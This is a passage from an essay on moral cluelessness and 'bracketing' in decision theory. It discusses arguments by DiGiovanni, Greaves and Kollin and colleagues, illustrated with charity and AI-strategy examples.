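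A commenter, Robi Rahman, replied that if we learn from a discovery which way our estimates are biased, we should correct them and act on the result. DiGiovanni answered that the discovery gives reasons for corrections in several directions, and we can't tell from it which correction is larger. Rahman's point would hold if most discoveries called for corrections in the same direction. For example, if nine of the last ten considerations a field discovered had counted against its plans, its members would have good reason to expect the next one to as well. No one has compiled such a record for AI strategy.

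The cancelling reply therefore works for someone who already has a precise probability. Her estimate should already include any change she expects from further thought, so undiscovered considerations shouldn't move it in either direction on average. But this only makes her estimate self-consistent without supplying it, and it doesn't help someone who starts with a range of probabilities.

### How much the argument rules out

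Greaves worries that her conditions for complex cluelessness apply almost everywhere. Governments face conflicting considerations of different kinds when deciding whether to raise taxes or go to war, and individuals face them when choosing a job or deciding whether to give up caffeine. Most people handle such choices without feeling paralysed. Either they are wrong to be calm, or the conditions don't capture what is special about the hard cases.

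DiGiovanni replies that a person is clueless only past a threshold, when the comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in what she doesn't know. Someone choosing a job understands what usually makes a job go well and can learn from other people's experience, so moderate changes in her assumptions may not change the answer. *The Train to Arbitraryland*, another competition entry, objects that it is unclear when a person should stop trusting a best guess and suspend judgment instead. It also argues that a person can justifiably compare actions by their total effects in at least some contrived situations.

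When a commenter asked in August 2026 how often people are clueless about the total good, DiGiovanni answered that today they probably are when comparing any two actions. That includes protecting AI models from theft, a measure hardly anyone disputes. His standard also covers the medical examples, since the CAST investigators couldn't trace how the patients' survival would affect later generations. We can still say that the heart drugs were harmful, because we mean that they killed patients.

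Some philosophers think the uncertainty about AI isn't severe enough to rule out an estimate. Greaves and MacAskill wrote in 2021 that no reasonable set of probabilities would include one on which efforts to reduce AI risk save only 0.001 lives per $100. Kollin and colleagues consider this overconfident, because safety efforts can backfire. Cutting nuclear arsenals might weaken deterrence, for example, and research on new pathogens might help someone make a weapon. These examples show that backfiring is possible, but both sides rely on judgment to say how large the risk is.

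### Setting some consequences aside

Kollin and colleagues propose bracketing, a way to keep acting on consequences while admitting to cluelessness. A person sets aside the effects she has no idea how to judge and decides based on the rest. The co-authors include DiGiovanni and Clifton, who resigned as director of the Center on Long-Term Risk over doubts of this kind.

They illustrate it with Mogensen's two charities. Bed nets bring a benefit of 10 to a child with malaria, and granting a wish brings a benefit of 1 to a different child. The effect on future generations is worth −100 if resources run out and +50 if they don't. The chance of running out is 30% if the donor grants the wish, and between 30% and 80% if she buys nets. The wish therefore has an expected value of 6, and the nets have an expected value between −60 and +15. Neither option is better if the donor counts every effect,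 but if she sets future generations aside, she compares 10 with 1 and should buy the nets.

A decision-maker's choice can depend on how she groups the people affected. Suppose plan A gives Ann a benefit of 1 and gives 10 to either Ben or Cleo, but nobody can predict which. Plan B gives Ann nothing and gives 20 to whichever of Ben and Cleo would get nothing under plan A. It is unclear which plan is better for Ben or for Cleo. In "bottom-up" bracketing, the decision-maker considers each person separately, so she sets Ben and Cleo aside and chooses plan A for Ann's sake, even though plan B is certain to produce a total benefit of 20 instead of 11.

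Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer a "top-down" version, in which one looks for the largest groups for whom the comparison is clear. Here that group is all three people together, and the comparison favors plan B. *Bottom-Up Bracketing*, a competition entry written under the pseudonym Impartial Partially (2026), defends the other version on the ground that what matters is how an action affects each person.

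Both versions can also rank three options in a circle, with each beaten by another. A person who followed such a ranking one step at a time might make a series of trades that left her with something worse than she started with. Kollin and colleagues show that she can avoid this by planning the whole sequence of choices in advance, but they aren't confident that their method is the best.

A medical trial that counts deaths over ten months leaves out everything that happens afterwards, and bracketing offers a justification for doing so. It could also justify a similar reversal rate for AI strategy, limited to effects that people can judge, such as thefts of AI models or the cost of a programme over five years. Researchers could work towards estimating that rate with a register of predictions.

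Bracketing would be less useful to the legislator, because she wants to merge the AGI projects mainly to prevent a catastrophe and improve the long-run future. If she is clueless about those effects, she would have to set aside her main reason for the policy. Kollin and colleagues accept this consequence and conclude that their approach favours work with nearer and clearer benefits. DiGiovanni also doubts bracketing because the choice of which effects to group together as the ones a person can weigh seems arbitrary. The legislator would favour the merger if she counted the lower risk of an accident in the next ten years but not the higher risk of a coup, and oppose it if she did the reverse.
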